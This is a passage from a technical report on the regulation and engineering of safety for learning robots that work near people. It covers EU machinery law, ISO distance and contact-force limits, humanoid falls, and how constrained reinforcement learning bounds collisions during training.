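In the last design, it doesn't help the manufacturer to claim that the policy has no safety function. If the learned avoidance doesn't count as protection, nothing protects the assembler, and the machine fails the essential requirements.

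The conventional sensor and controller have their own rules, because Part B lists both devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. Suppliers normally deal with those rules before the workshop buys the parts. The workshop can then keep training its policy without changing the parts the safety case relies on. Approving each new policy version is a matter for later, but it is much simpler when the version has no safety function.

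Under this arrangement, a simple sensor may stop the arm too often because it can't tell a hand from a part, or it may miss one finger beside the gripper. A neural network might do better at both, but the need for outside assessment could discourage someone from building it. However, a network's rare failures are very hard to measure in advance, and training near people is a bad time to find them. For now, the conventional safeguard seems the better choice, with an added learned detector that can make the arm stop earlier but can never overrule the safeguard.

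### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" in either of its two lists of definitions (Article 3 and Annex III). Everyone can agree that the term covers a hand detector that keeps learning at the customer's site, but people dispute whether it covers one that learned in the factory and has not changed since.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the term broadly. It holds that the evolution happens during training and its effects appear during operation. The unpredictability that worried regulators is present in any trained model, so most machine-learning components in machines would probably fall under the stricter rules. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, also reads it broadly, treating the passage on self-evolving behaviour as the Regulation's definition of AI. Both companies stand to gain if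 more manufacturers need help with compliance, which is a reason to check their reasoning against the text but not to dismiss it.

The text favours a narrower reading. In the recitals, the European Union refers to risks that might arise during the product's lifecycle from an intended evolution of its behaviour, and Annex III has similar wording. A frozen detector will not evolve in this way. Annex I also mentions self-evolving behaviour and machine learning separately, and one of the two phrases would be redundant if every trained model were self-evolving.

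The broad reading makes more sense as safety policy. If a network's training data included no gloved hands, it will miss the assembler's glove whether it is frozen or still learning. The European Union's criteria for placing products in Part A include uncertainty in the methods for assessing their risks, and stopping training does little to reduce that uncertainty.

Official guidance has not yet settled the matter. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group endorsed four draft chapters, including one that covers the five-year log, but the draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval. The official guidance won't be binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear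 rule on seat belts, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

The dispute has limited practical effect. A hand detector sold as a separate product belongs in Part B even if it is frozen, because it detects people. Its maker needs a notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant, and members of the expert group were concerned that existing standards cover AI only partly. The dispute matters most for a frozen detector that the robot's manufacturer builds in and never sells separately. That manufacturer should ask a notified body before settling the design. An arm with a conventional safeguard falls outside Part A under either reading.

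A robot that has a frozen network but still adapts using a memory of its past attempts probably qualifies even on the narrow reading, because the Regulation refers to self-evolving "behaviour or logic".

### Cars, drones and research robots

The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's separate approval law for cars and trucks, so it does not apply to a learning car. It does apply to machinery mounted on a vehicle, so a robot arm on a delivery truck has to comply. The Regulation also excludes means of transport by air, including many drones. It may partly cover a small delivery robot on the pavement, because its recitals include road transport that no other EU act covers, except for the risks of circulating on public roads. It has no exclusion for humanoid robots as such.

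The most important exclusion for training covers machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". All of those conditions must hold. A robot hand that a university builds for a six-month experiment probably meets them. A standard arm from a catalogue does not, because its maker did not design it specially for research, although a temporary rig that researchers build around it might. A cell where a company trains its commercial robots for years is hard to describe as temporary. A customer's factory is not a laboratory, so a start-up that lets robots learn among its customers' workers can't avoid the Regulation by calling the work research.

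The exclusion removes duties about the product but not the employer's duties. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, employers must assess the risks to their staff and prevent them, at the source where possible. A 2009 directive sets minimum requirements for work equipment, including guards and stop controls, and these apply even where no product law does. Both directives still protect a laboratory technician who resets parts beside an experimental arm.

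The framework directive protects workers, including trainees, but volunteer test subjects may not count as workers. Universities usually rely on ethics review and national liability law for them. A laboratory that trains robots around volunteers would do well to apply the Machinery Regulation's requirements even where it doesn't have to, especially those on separate safety functions and movement space.

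### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied to machinery alongside the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this on 27 July 2026, and most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, including rules on training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the new requirements.

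The change came out of a dispute about duplicate regulation. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), the European Parliament wanted to remove several kinds of product from the Act, including toys and medical devices, arguing that they were already heavily regulated. The final law removed machinery but kept toys and medical devices.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that machinery now lacks equivalent AI rules until 2028. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. But the same amending law postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for products to 2 August 2028, so moving machinery out of those duties creates a gap only if the Commission misses its deadline. The Machinery Regulation also has recording duties for self-evolving machines.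 The criticism is stronger if the braking system is frozen, because those recording duties would not apply to it on the narrow reading of "self-evolving".

The workbench arm with a conventional safeguard is largely unaffected. Under the amended Act, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people. A policy that only fetches parts isn't meant to protect anyone, and its failure shouldn't endanger anyone if there is an adequate independent safeguard. Without that safeguard, the policy could well count as a safety component.

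The amendments also let member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, under national frameworks that ensure a high level of protection. The stated purpose of these tests is to check whether a system meets the requirements, which may not cover months of trial and error among people.

### The United States and China

American federal law has no comparable set of requirements that an industrial robot must meet before sale. The main duty falls on the employer, whom the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting their power before repairs. A powered arm that can strike a person has been a recognised hazard for decades,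 whatever produced its motion. This weakens any argument by an employer that nobody could have recognised a strange learned motion as a hazard.

China's Work Safety Law also places duties on the employer, including one that suits learning robots well. A company that introduces new technology or equipment must understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and give its workers special training. Chinese national standards for industrial robots draw heavily on the international ISO standards, on which American industry also bases its own. A company that trains the same arm in all three places will find the most explicit rules on learning in the EU, but can use much the same physical limits in all three.

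## Setting limits on distance, speed, force and falling

Engineers protect the assembler by limiting distances, speeds and forces, because a controller can check these but cannot check whether an arm is about to hurt someone. In speed and separation monitoring, the arm must be able to stop before a person can reach it. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them. Both methods work whatever the policy does, provided a separate controller enforces the limits.

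### The standards for industrial and service robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) includes both methods in ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the bare robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper, workpieces and task program. In the 2025 edition, ISO moved most of its guidance on robots that share space with people from a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, into Part 2. It also avoided the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm sold as safe around people may stop being safe when somebody fits a different gripper.

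The standard is voluntary, but the European Commission listed both its parts as harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A workshop that wants to rely on the standard once the Machinery Regulation applies should check that the Commission has listed it under the Regulation too.

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces such as factories, warehouses and laboratories, where the only people near the robot are working adults. It excludes consumer products, medical uses, service robots and any place open to the public. It therefore covers the workbench arm but not a humanoid that dances in a restaurant.

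Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots: mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It adds requirements for users who are not trained operators and who may be in constant contact with the robot, such as someone wearing a walking aid. A company whose robot learns to fetch cups in homes should start from ISO 13482 and not assume that the industrial limits below suit a household.

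### Keeping enough distance to stop

When the assembler reaches forward, the hand and the gripper may be moving towards each other. The arm has to stop before they meet. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula for the necessary distance from the current edition of ISO 13855:

S = K·T + S_M + D_DS + Z

- K·T is how far the person can move before the arm stands still. K is the approach speed: 2,000 mm/s for hands and arms, or 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the total time from detecting the person to standstill, including the reaction time of the sensor and controller and the braking time of the arm.
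- S_M is how far the arm itself travels in that time.
- D_DS allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor responds.
- Z covers measurement error and other uncertainties, such as brakes that weaken with age.

Pilz gives the arm's travel as S_M = v₀T − ½d·t_m² + ½a·t_r². Here v₀ is the arm's speed when the sensor detects the person, d is its deceleration, t_m is the braking time, and a is any acceleration during the reaction time t_r. For a learning arm, v₀ should be the highest speed the separate controller allows, not the policy's usual speed. The arm can't accelerate beyond that speed, so a is then zero.

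Pilz explains that an engineer who measures the braking time, T, should use the highest of ten measurements. For a programmed robot, the engineer can take these measurements along the path the robot will actually use. A learning arm may stop anywhere in its permitted space, so the engineer should test it fully stretched out, at top speed and with the heaviest part in the gripper.

### A protective distance for the workbench arm

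Suppose the sensor and controller of the workbench arm react in 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes at 5,000 mm/s², D_DS is 100 mm and Z is 50 mm. From a top speed of 1,000 mm/s, the arm needs another 0.2 seconds to stop. These values are invented but plausible. The table compares 1,000 mm/s with 250 mm/s, which IBF Solutions gives as the maximum for the "reduced speed" function in ISO 10218-2.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1,000 mm/s | Arm at 250 mm/s |
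|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, K·T | 1,600 × 0.30 = 480 mm | 2,000 × 0.15 = 300 mm |
| Arm's travel, S_M | 200 mm | 31 mm |
| Reach past the sensor, D_DS | 100 mm | 100 mm |
| Uncertainty, Z | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| Protective distance, S | 830 mm | 481 mm |

The approach speeds differ because of a rule in ISO 13855. If the calculation with 2,000 mm/s gives a distance of more than 500 mm, the engineer may use 1,600 mm/s, as long as the final distance is at least 500 mm. At the higher arm speed, the calculation with 2,000 mm/s gives 950 mm, so the lower approach speed is allowed.

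At 1,000 mm/s, the arm has to start braking when the assembler's hand is 83 cm away. That is longer than most people's arms, so the robot would stop almost every time the assembler leaned forward. Cutting the speed to 250 mm/s reduces the distance to 48 cm. Slowing down further can't reduce it below about 35 cm, because the hand covers 20 cm during the reaction time and the two fixed allowances add 15 cm.

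With these values, the arm can't pass a part into a waiting hand, but it can put the part on the marked spot while the assembler's hands are half a metre away, and then retreat. The reaction time is worth improving, because at 250 mm/s a sensor and controller that reacted in 0.05 seconds would reduce the required separation by about 11 cm.

This example is only an illustration. ISO (2024) added the calculation with a moving hazard to ISO 13855 for mobile machines. For robot arms, ISO 10218-2 has a binding annex on separation distance and still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010* notes that the 2010 edition does not consider people who run, jump or fall. An assembler who trips and falls towards the arm may therefore exceed the assumed approach speed and reach the arm before it stops.

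### Limiting the force of contact

The arm can work closer to the assembler if a collision with it does no harm. The acceptable force depends on whether the person can move away. ISO calls contact "transient" if the body part can recoil, for example when the arm bumps a raised hand. It calls contact "quasi-static" if the arm can clamp the body part against something else, for example a hand against the bench.

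The limits in ISO/TS 15066 also appear in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The limit for a clamped hand is 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 14 kg, and the limit for a free impact is twice that, 280 N. The limit for the face is only 65 N, with no higher allowance for impacts. Each location on the body also has a pressure limit, which for a clamped hand ranges from 190 to 300 N/cm². Pressure limits matter for thin edges, which concentrate a small force on very little skin.

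Limiting force is not enough by itself. DGUV advises designers to lay out the workspace so that the robot can't touch the head, and it must never touch the eyes or larynx. If clamping is unavoidable, it should affect only the hands and arms, and people must be able to free themselves, for example with a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

Engineers check the limits by driving the robot into a measuring device with a spring that imitates the body part. DGUV's rules for these measurements suit learning robots well. Engineers can rely on speed and force limits only if safety functions enforce them, and otherwise have to assume the worst the arm can do. DGUV also calls for new measurements after a program change, which would be impractical if every policy update counted as one. The workshop can avoid repeating the measurements after each update by testing the most forceful motion that the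 enforced limits allow, since no update can exceed it.

DGUV accepts measurements of a few selected contacts if the engineer has planned the robot's paths well. If the arm could approach the bench from any direction, the engineer would have to consider far more contacts. The fixed delivery path proposed earlier for the workbench would avoid much of this work.

Even gentle contact shouldn't become routine. An exploring arm could bump the assembler's wrist 50 times a day without exceeding any limit. DGUV wants contact kept to a minimum, so the workshop should log each bump as a fault and change the setup if bumps keep happening.

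### From a force limit to a speed limit

Contact force rises so quickly that the arm can do little about it once a collision starts, so it is safer to limit the arm's speed beforehand. Robotiq's *The New ISO/TS 15066 is Now Out, What's Next?* describes how the specification sets this limit by treating each body part as a spring.

Suppose the arm, with an effective moving mass m_R, hits a hand of mass m_H at speed v, and the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact. The hand's tissue compresses until arm and hand move at the same speed. The energy that goes into the compression is ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H). A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within its limit:

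v_max = F_max / √(μk)

DGUV's tables list a force limit of 280 N for a free impact on the hand and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. If the effective mass is 4 kg for the arm and its load and 0.6 kg for the hand, the reduced mass μ is 0.52 kg and the highest allowed speed is 280 / √(0.52 × 75,000), or about 1.4 m/s.

A hand lying on the bench can't recoil, so the calculation treats it as an immovable mass. This raises μ to the full 4 kg and lowers the speed limit to 0.51 m/s. After the first peak, the force must also stay within 140 N, which requires a separate limit on how hard the motors can push.

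Now suppose the arm is holding a steel part whose edge touches the hand over an area of 0.2 cm². The lowest pressure limit for the hand is 380 N/cm² in a free impact and 190 N/cm² when clamped. If the force spreads evenly over that area, the limits allow only 76 N at the peak and 38 N afterwards.

| Contact with the hand | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface, hand free to move | 280 N | 1.4 m/s |
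| Blunt surface, hand on the bench | 280 N peak, then 140 N | 0.51 m/s |
| Edge of a part, hand free to move | 76 N | 0.38 m/s |
| Edge of a part, hand on the bench | 76 N peak, then 38 N | 0.14 m/s |

The same arm may move ten times faster in the safest case than in the most dangerous one. This is consistent with DGUV's experience that clamping pressure from the edges of tools and workpieces usually determines the design. Rounding the gripper, padding it or holding parts with their edges facing away from the assembler may therefore gain more speed than months of work on the policy.

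In the second case, the force peaks about 11 milliseconds after contact. A policy that issues 30 commands a second has 33 milliseconds between commands, so it will usually issue none before the peak. However well it has learned to react to touch, it can't prevent this peak.

The speeds in the table are planning estimates and do not replace measurements. In real contact, pressure at the corner of an edge is higher than the average, and the motors keep pushing until the controller detects it.

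### Where the contact limits come from

The pressure limits come from an experiment in which researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people at 29 places on the body to find the onset of pain, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. DGUV says each limit is the third quartile of the measured values, so about three quarters of the subjects had already begun to feel pain at that pressure. A robot that complies with the limits can therefore still cause pain, though it should not cause injury.

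The force limits have a weaker basis. According to DGUV, they draw on a review of 180 publications and are meant to stay below the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. The limits are doubled for free impacts, based on two more publications. DGUV considers these values conservative enough.

Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, point out that nobody had verified the force limits or the stiffness values in experiments on people. The Fraunhofer IFF, the research institute where Behrens works, struck and pinched over 100 volunteers with a pendulum and a pressure gauge to obtain better ones. Its limits for free impacts differ a lot from the older ones:

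| Place on the body | Older limit, clamped | Older limit, free impact | Newer limit, free impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 65 N | No higher allowance | 70 N |
| Shoulder joint | 210 N | 420 N | 110 N |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 280 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 80 N |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 320 N | 170 N |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 280 N | 250 N |
| Pad of the forefinger | 140 N | 280 N | 410 N |

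The older values look reasonable for the hand but far too permissive for the trunk. With the newer force and stiffness for the shoulder, the spring model allows little more than a third of the speed the older values allow. This matters at the workbench because an assembler who leans over the tray puts a shoulder or the chest where the robot arm normally encounters parts.

Some of the difference may arise because the older force limits are meant to prevent slight injuries, while the newer tests appear to have measured the onset of pain, which usually comes earlier. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* treats both as possible criteria, depending on the risk of collision, and counts swelling or a small bruise as the onset of injury. The newer data also have gaps, because the volunteers were all of working age and the researchers did not test impacts on the neck muscle, where they considered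 the health risk too serious.

Behrens and Zimmermann also warn against combining the new limits with the old springs, since the measurements would be wrong. IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, has published a conversion table to correct for differences between the springs in measuring devices and real bodies.

ISO said in its 2016 specification that it expected the values to change. The 2025 standard gives the contact limits in an annex, as guidance rather than requirements. Until the experts agree, a workshop could calculate the speed twice, once with the older force and stiffness and once with the newer pair, and enforce the lower result. Training would be slower, but the assembler wouldn't be hurt if the higher speed turned out to be unsafe.

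### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The workbench arm has brakes that hold it in place after its controller cuts the power, but a humanoid falls over without power. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, told ZDNet Korea that these robots need constant control to keep their balance, so a safety standard has to cover the risk of such a fall.

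Digit 5, a humanoid that the US company Agility unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, and the fall would release about 1,100 joules. The spring model with DGUV's older values gives a limit of about 2.5 joules for an impact on the shoulder. Only part of the fall's energy would go into a person underneath, but even one percent would be several times that limit. A speed limit on the motors can't solve this, because the energy comes from gravity.

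One response is to delay the power cut. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, from heise online, describes an emergency stop for an earlier version of the robot that keeps the motors powered until the robot comes to rest without falling. Engineers call this a category 1 stop. It works only while the battery, the motors and the balance controller work, so it doesn't help if one of them has caused the emergency.

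Another response is to lower the robot before anyone is near. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Digit 5 uses cameras or similar sensors and AI software to look for people, then moves out of the way, stops or sits down. In Agility's promotional video, it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has a shorter distance to fall, and it can reach much less of the floor if it tips over.

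However, the robot has to kneel before a person comes close enough to be hit if it falls. Digit 5 can reach to a height of 2.2 m, so if it fell with its arms raised, it could hit someone 2.2 m away. If it took 2 seconds to kneel (an assumed figure), a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m in that time. The robot would therefore have to detect that person at least 5.4 m away, plus a margin for reaction time and measurement error. It can't see that far around many warehouse corners, so it would probably have to slow down or wait at blind ones.

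Agility is still developing these safeguards. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* states that the only certified safety function on the third generation of Digit was a remote emergency stop. Before the launch of Digit 5, Melonee Wise of Agility told Tech Briefs that "zero" humanoids could safely work among people. According to techAU, a separate safety controller triggers Digit 5's responses. techAU also reports that the first customers will get the robot in the first half of 2027, so for now its performance around people is known only from Agility's claims.

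ISO is working on a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. The experts could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so the standard will cover industrial mobile robots that can fall when they lose power, including two-legged and four-legged ones. ZDNet Korea reports that the project began in May 2025, has a target of about May 2028, and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. In September 2026 a committee was reviewing the draft, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, and ISO's member countries still had to vote on it. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility proposed the standard. The company knows the problem well, but it also has an interest in a standard that its own robot can meet.

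Falls are a normal part of training a legged robot, so the best safeguard at present is to keep people out of any area where it could land. The kneeling motion should also stay outside training, so that no update can change it.

### Sharp tools, hot liquids, dropped loads and children

The limits on distance and force address the risk of a moving machine hitting or crushing someone. Other injuries can happen even if the arm stays within every limit.

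Control Design reports that at a 2016 conference, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether it is acceptable for a force-limited robot to handle a knife. The pressure limits suggest that it isn't. A blade that touches the hand over a hundredth of a square centimetre reaches the free-impact limit at 3.8 N, less than the weight of half a litre of water. A real blade may cut at even lower forces, and the limits are based on measurements of blunt pressure. The assembler should stay out of reach while the arm holds a blade, or the blade should have a cover that only comes off inside a guard.

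A load can be dangerous without being sharp. ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a large, harmless box of paper tissues. Its standard does not cover hazards from loads such as molten metal and acids. When a robot carries a hot drink, a sudden stop meant to protect people can injure them, because the liquid keeps moving after the cup stops. A robot learning to carry drinks should practise with cold water, and an engineer should choose its speed so that it can brake without spilling.

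Dropped parts are more relevant to the workbench. A 500-gram part that slips from a height of 1 metre hits the floor at 4.4 m/s, even if the arm was moving slowly. It may land on the assembler's foot, which DGUV's table does not cover. If the gripper opens at bench height, 90 cm above the floor, while the arm is moving at 1 m/s, the part flies about 43 cm sideways. Grippers that keep their hold without power, a raised edge on the bench and safety shoes would help. Using foam copies of the parts during early training at the shared bench would remove most of the danger.

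The distances and contact limits can't be relied on for children, because ISO wrote the industrial standard for working adults and the volunteers in the newer contact study were of working age. A small child's face may also be level with an adult's abdomen. DGUV limits the force of a free impact to 220 N on the abdomen and 65 N on the face, so a robot set up for adults could hit a child in the face with more than three times the permitted force. Children may also run at the robot or try to climb on it. A workshop that holds an open day should therefore switch off its learning arm before families arrive.

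## Choosing between average, probabilistic and absolute constraints

An engineer who has set a limit for the workbench arm still has to decide how strictly training must respect it. "The arm must not hit the assembler's hands" can mean four quite different things:

| Form of the limit | What it requires at the workbench |
|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Each collision costs points, but the arm may have any number of them |
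| Average limit | The expected number of collisions per episode stays below a set value |
| Probabilistic limit | The chance of any collision in the whole training run stays below a set value |
| Absolute limit | A condition that rules out collisions holds at every step of every episode |

Robots often combine several of these types of constraint. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) gives the example of a robot with strict limits on its motors and softer limits on where it may go.

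### A penalty in the reward

The simplest method subtracts points from the reward for each collision. Suppose the arm can deliver parts at three speeds, with these invented results (the collision rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic short):

| Delivery | Reward per episode | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 9 | 0.2 |
| Slow | 8.3 | 0.05 |

With a penalty of 2 points per collision, fast, medium and slow delivery total 9, 8.6 and 8.2 points. Training favours fast delivery, which hits a hand in about every other episode, because the time saved earns more points than the extra collisions lose. Medium delivery scores highest if the penalty is between about 3.3 and 4.7 points, and slow delivery scores highest above that. To choose the right penalty, the engineer would need to know the collision rates in advance, but can only measure them by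 letting the arm hit people.

A huge penalty doesn't solve the problem. At 1,000 points per collision, even slow delivery loses about 42 points per episode, so the best policy is to leave the parts in the tray. Thumm and Althoff (2022) argue in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* that no reward can settle the conflict between safety and speed for every situation.

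In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared a penalty method with other methods on eight simulated tasks, such as reaching for a target with a two-link arm. They called a policy safe if its average cost per episode, a count of unsafe behaviour, ended below 25. The penalty method produced safe policies on seven tasks at the easiest level, but on only three at the middle level and two at the hardest.

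### A limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the cost separate. The learner still looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward J(π), but only among policies whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, for example 1 if the arm hits a hand and 0 otherwise. The engineer now chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a penalty in points.

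The discount factor γ needs to be chosen carefully because it gives later collisions less weight. If γ is 0.99 and the arm receives 30 commands a second, a collision ten seconds into an episode counts only 5% as much as one at the start. But most collisions would probably happen at the end, when the arm brings the part to the assembler. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a separate discount factor for the cost, which an engineer can set much closer to 1.

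Lagrangian methods solve this problem by turning it back into a penalty that changes during training. The learner maximises J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes, it updates λ with a step size α:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty weight on constraint violations. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

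Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode, α is 10 and λ starts at 0. For simplicity, there is no discounting, and the learner immediately switches to whichever delivery has the highest reward after subtracting λ for each collision.

| Batch of 100 episodes | λ | Best delivery | Collisions per episode | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0.5 | 0 + 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Medium | 0.2 | 4 + 10 × 0.1 = 5 |
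| 3 | 5 | Slow | 0.05 | 5 − 10 × 0.05 = 4.5 |

After three updates, the arm has hit the assembler's hands about 75 times in 300 episodes, although the limit would have allowed 30. The penalty for each collision rises only after the collision rate has exceeded the limit, so the robot learns to respect the limit only after exceeding it. A higher starting penalty would prevent some of these collisions, but the engineer would again have to guess its value.

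The improvement in the third batch doesn't last either, because at λ = 4.5 medium delivery scores highest again and the fourth batch breaks the limit. From then on, the arm repeats a cycle of one medium batch and two slow ones. Each cycle averages exactly 0.1 collisions per episode, even though the medium batch averages 0.2.

Real training runs also oscillate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the multiplier adds up past violations and therefore reacts late. A common remedy, PID control, also accounts for the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing.

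Constrained policy optimisation, a method from 2017, restricts each update instead. It searches only among policies close to the current one and picks the policy with the best predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. If the current policy exceeds the limit, the update may have to reduce the cost first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits this method with nearly satisfying the constraint, while Lagrangian methods are simpler to add to an existing algorithm. But the predictions are approximate, so the updated policy can still exceed the limit, and the limit applies only to the average cost.

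### Violations counted during training

On the easiest version of each task, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit throughout training, not only at the end.

In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods satisfied the constraint by the end of training, but three had violated it during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, which also restricts how far each update can change the policy, never violated it but barely learned to walk. In two other tasks, pushing a block and moving in a circle, every method violated the constraint noticeably because the learner first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

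The results also show that a good final score can hide violations during training. The method P3O most often achieved the highest reward among policies that were safe at the end. But it had the largest violations during training on nearly every task where any of the four methods broke the limit. On the humanoid task, its average excess was larger than the budget itself.

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded a limit of 25. The table compares a standard Lagrangian method with their own, which also estimates and corrects for disturbances during training. Both methods build on the PPO algorithm.

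| Simulated robot and task | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Car pressing buttons | 90% | 50% |
| Racing car reaching a goal | 81% | 47% |
| Car driving in a circle | 47% | 21% |
| Four-legged robot moving in a circle | 14% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot reaching a goal | 0.4% | 0% |

The robot's average cost on the task in the last row was below 5, so the limit of 25 hardly affected it, and the low figures there don't show that the standard method is safe for legged robots. The limit also allows some cost in every episode, so even 0% doesn't mean that nothing went wrong. For example, if each command during which the arm touched a hand had a cost of 1, a limit of 25 would permit 0.8 seconds of contact per episode.

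The new method is a clear improvement, but the way it gradually tightens its safety limit would be unacceptable around people. The limit starts looser, based on the robot's current cost. This makes sense in simulation, where the researchers ran all their tests, but at the shared bench it would allow the most collisions early in training, when the policy is at its worst.

The workbench arm might do worse than these robots because it relies on cameras. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced numerical measurements with small camera images, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the methods got less reward and were less able to stay within the limit.

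### A limit on the chance of any collision

A policy can satisfy an average limit and still have some very bad episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a simple problem. At each step, the learner can go left, which earns one point and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which adds neither points nor damage.

If average damage is limited to 5 units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Under this policy, one episode in six has no damage, but about 13% have more than 10 units. If every episode must stay within 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Both policies earn 5 points on average, so the stricter limit doesn't lower the average score in this case.

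At the workbench, even one serious collision may be too many. If training takes 6,000 one-minute episodes (100 hours) and each has only a 0.1% chance of a collision, the expected number of collisions is 6,000 × 0.001 = 6. The chance of finishing training without one is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%.

Now suppose the engineer wants at most a 1% chance of any collision in the whole run. If every episode carries the same independent risk p, then

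1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01

which gives p ≈ 1.7 in a million. That is about 600 times stricter than 0.1% per episode. The result hardly depends on the episodes being independent, because the chance of at least one collision can never exceed the sum of the chances for the individual episodes. The 1% also applies to only one training run, and a workshop that trained ten arms this way would have almost a 10% chance of a collision.

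It is impractical to confirm such a low risk by running the arm and counting collisions. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1.7 in a million, the arm would need about 1.8 million episodes without a collision. At one minute each, that would take 3.4 years of continuous operation, and the policy would have to stay the same throughout.

A strict enough average limit can in principle achieve the same thing. If the expected number of collisions over the whole run is at most 0.01, the chance of any collision is at most 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost function can imply a probabilistic constraint in this way, although the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent.

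A Lagrangian learner has to measure the collision rate, which is hard when collisions are rare. A policy 100 times too dangerous would cause about one collision in 6,000 episodes, and until that collision happens, its record looks the same as an acceptable policy's. The multiplier would increase only after the collision that the limit was supposed to prevent.

Engineers sometimes limit the average share of time that a robot spends in an unsafe state. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that limiting this average is necessary but not sufficient to keep the robot safe throughout an episode with high probability. An arm that is clear of the assembler's hands for 99.9% of its commands may still touch them during almost two commands a minute.

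A credible probabilistic limit has to rest on a model of the robot and its uncertainty, as well as on observed collisions. The probability may also refer to something other than the chance of a collision. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves under stated assumptions that its method satisfies its constraint with high probability in every training episode. But the constraint is a limit on expected cost, so the theorem bounds the chance of a collision only if the engineer chooses the cost and limit for that purpose.

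### A condition that holds at every step

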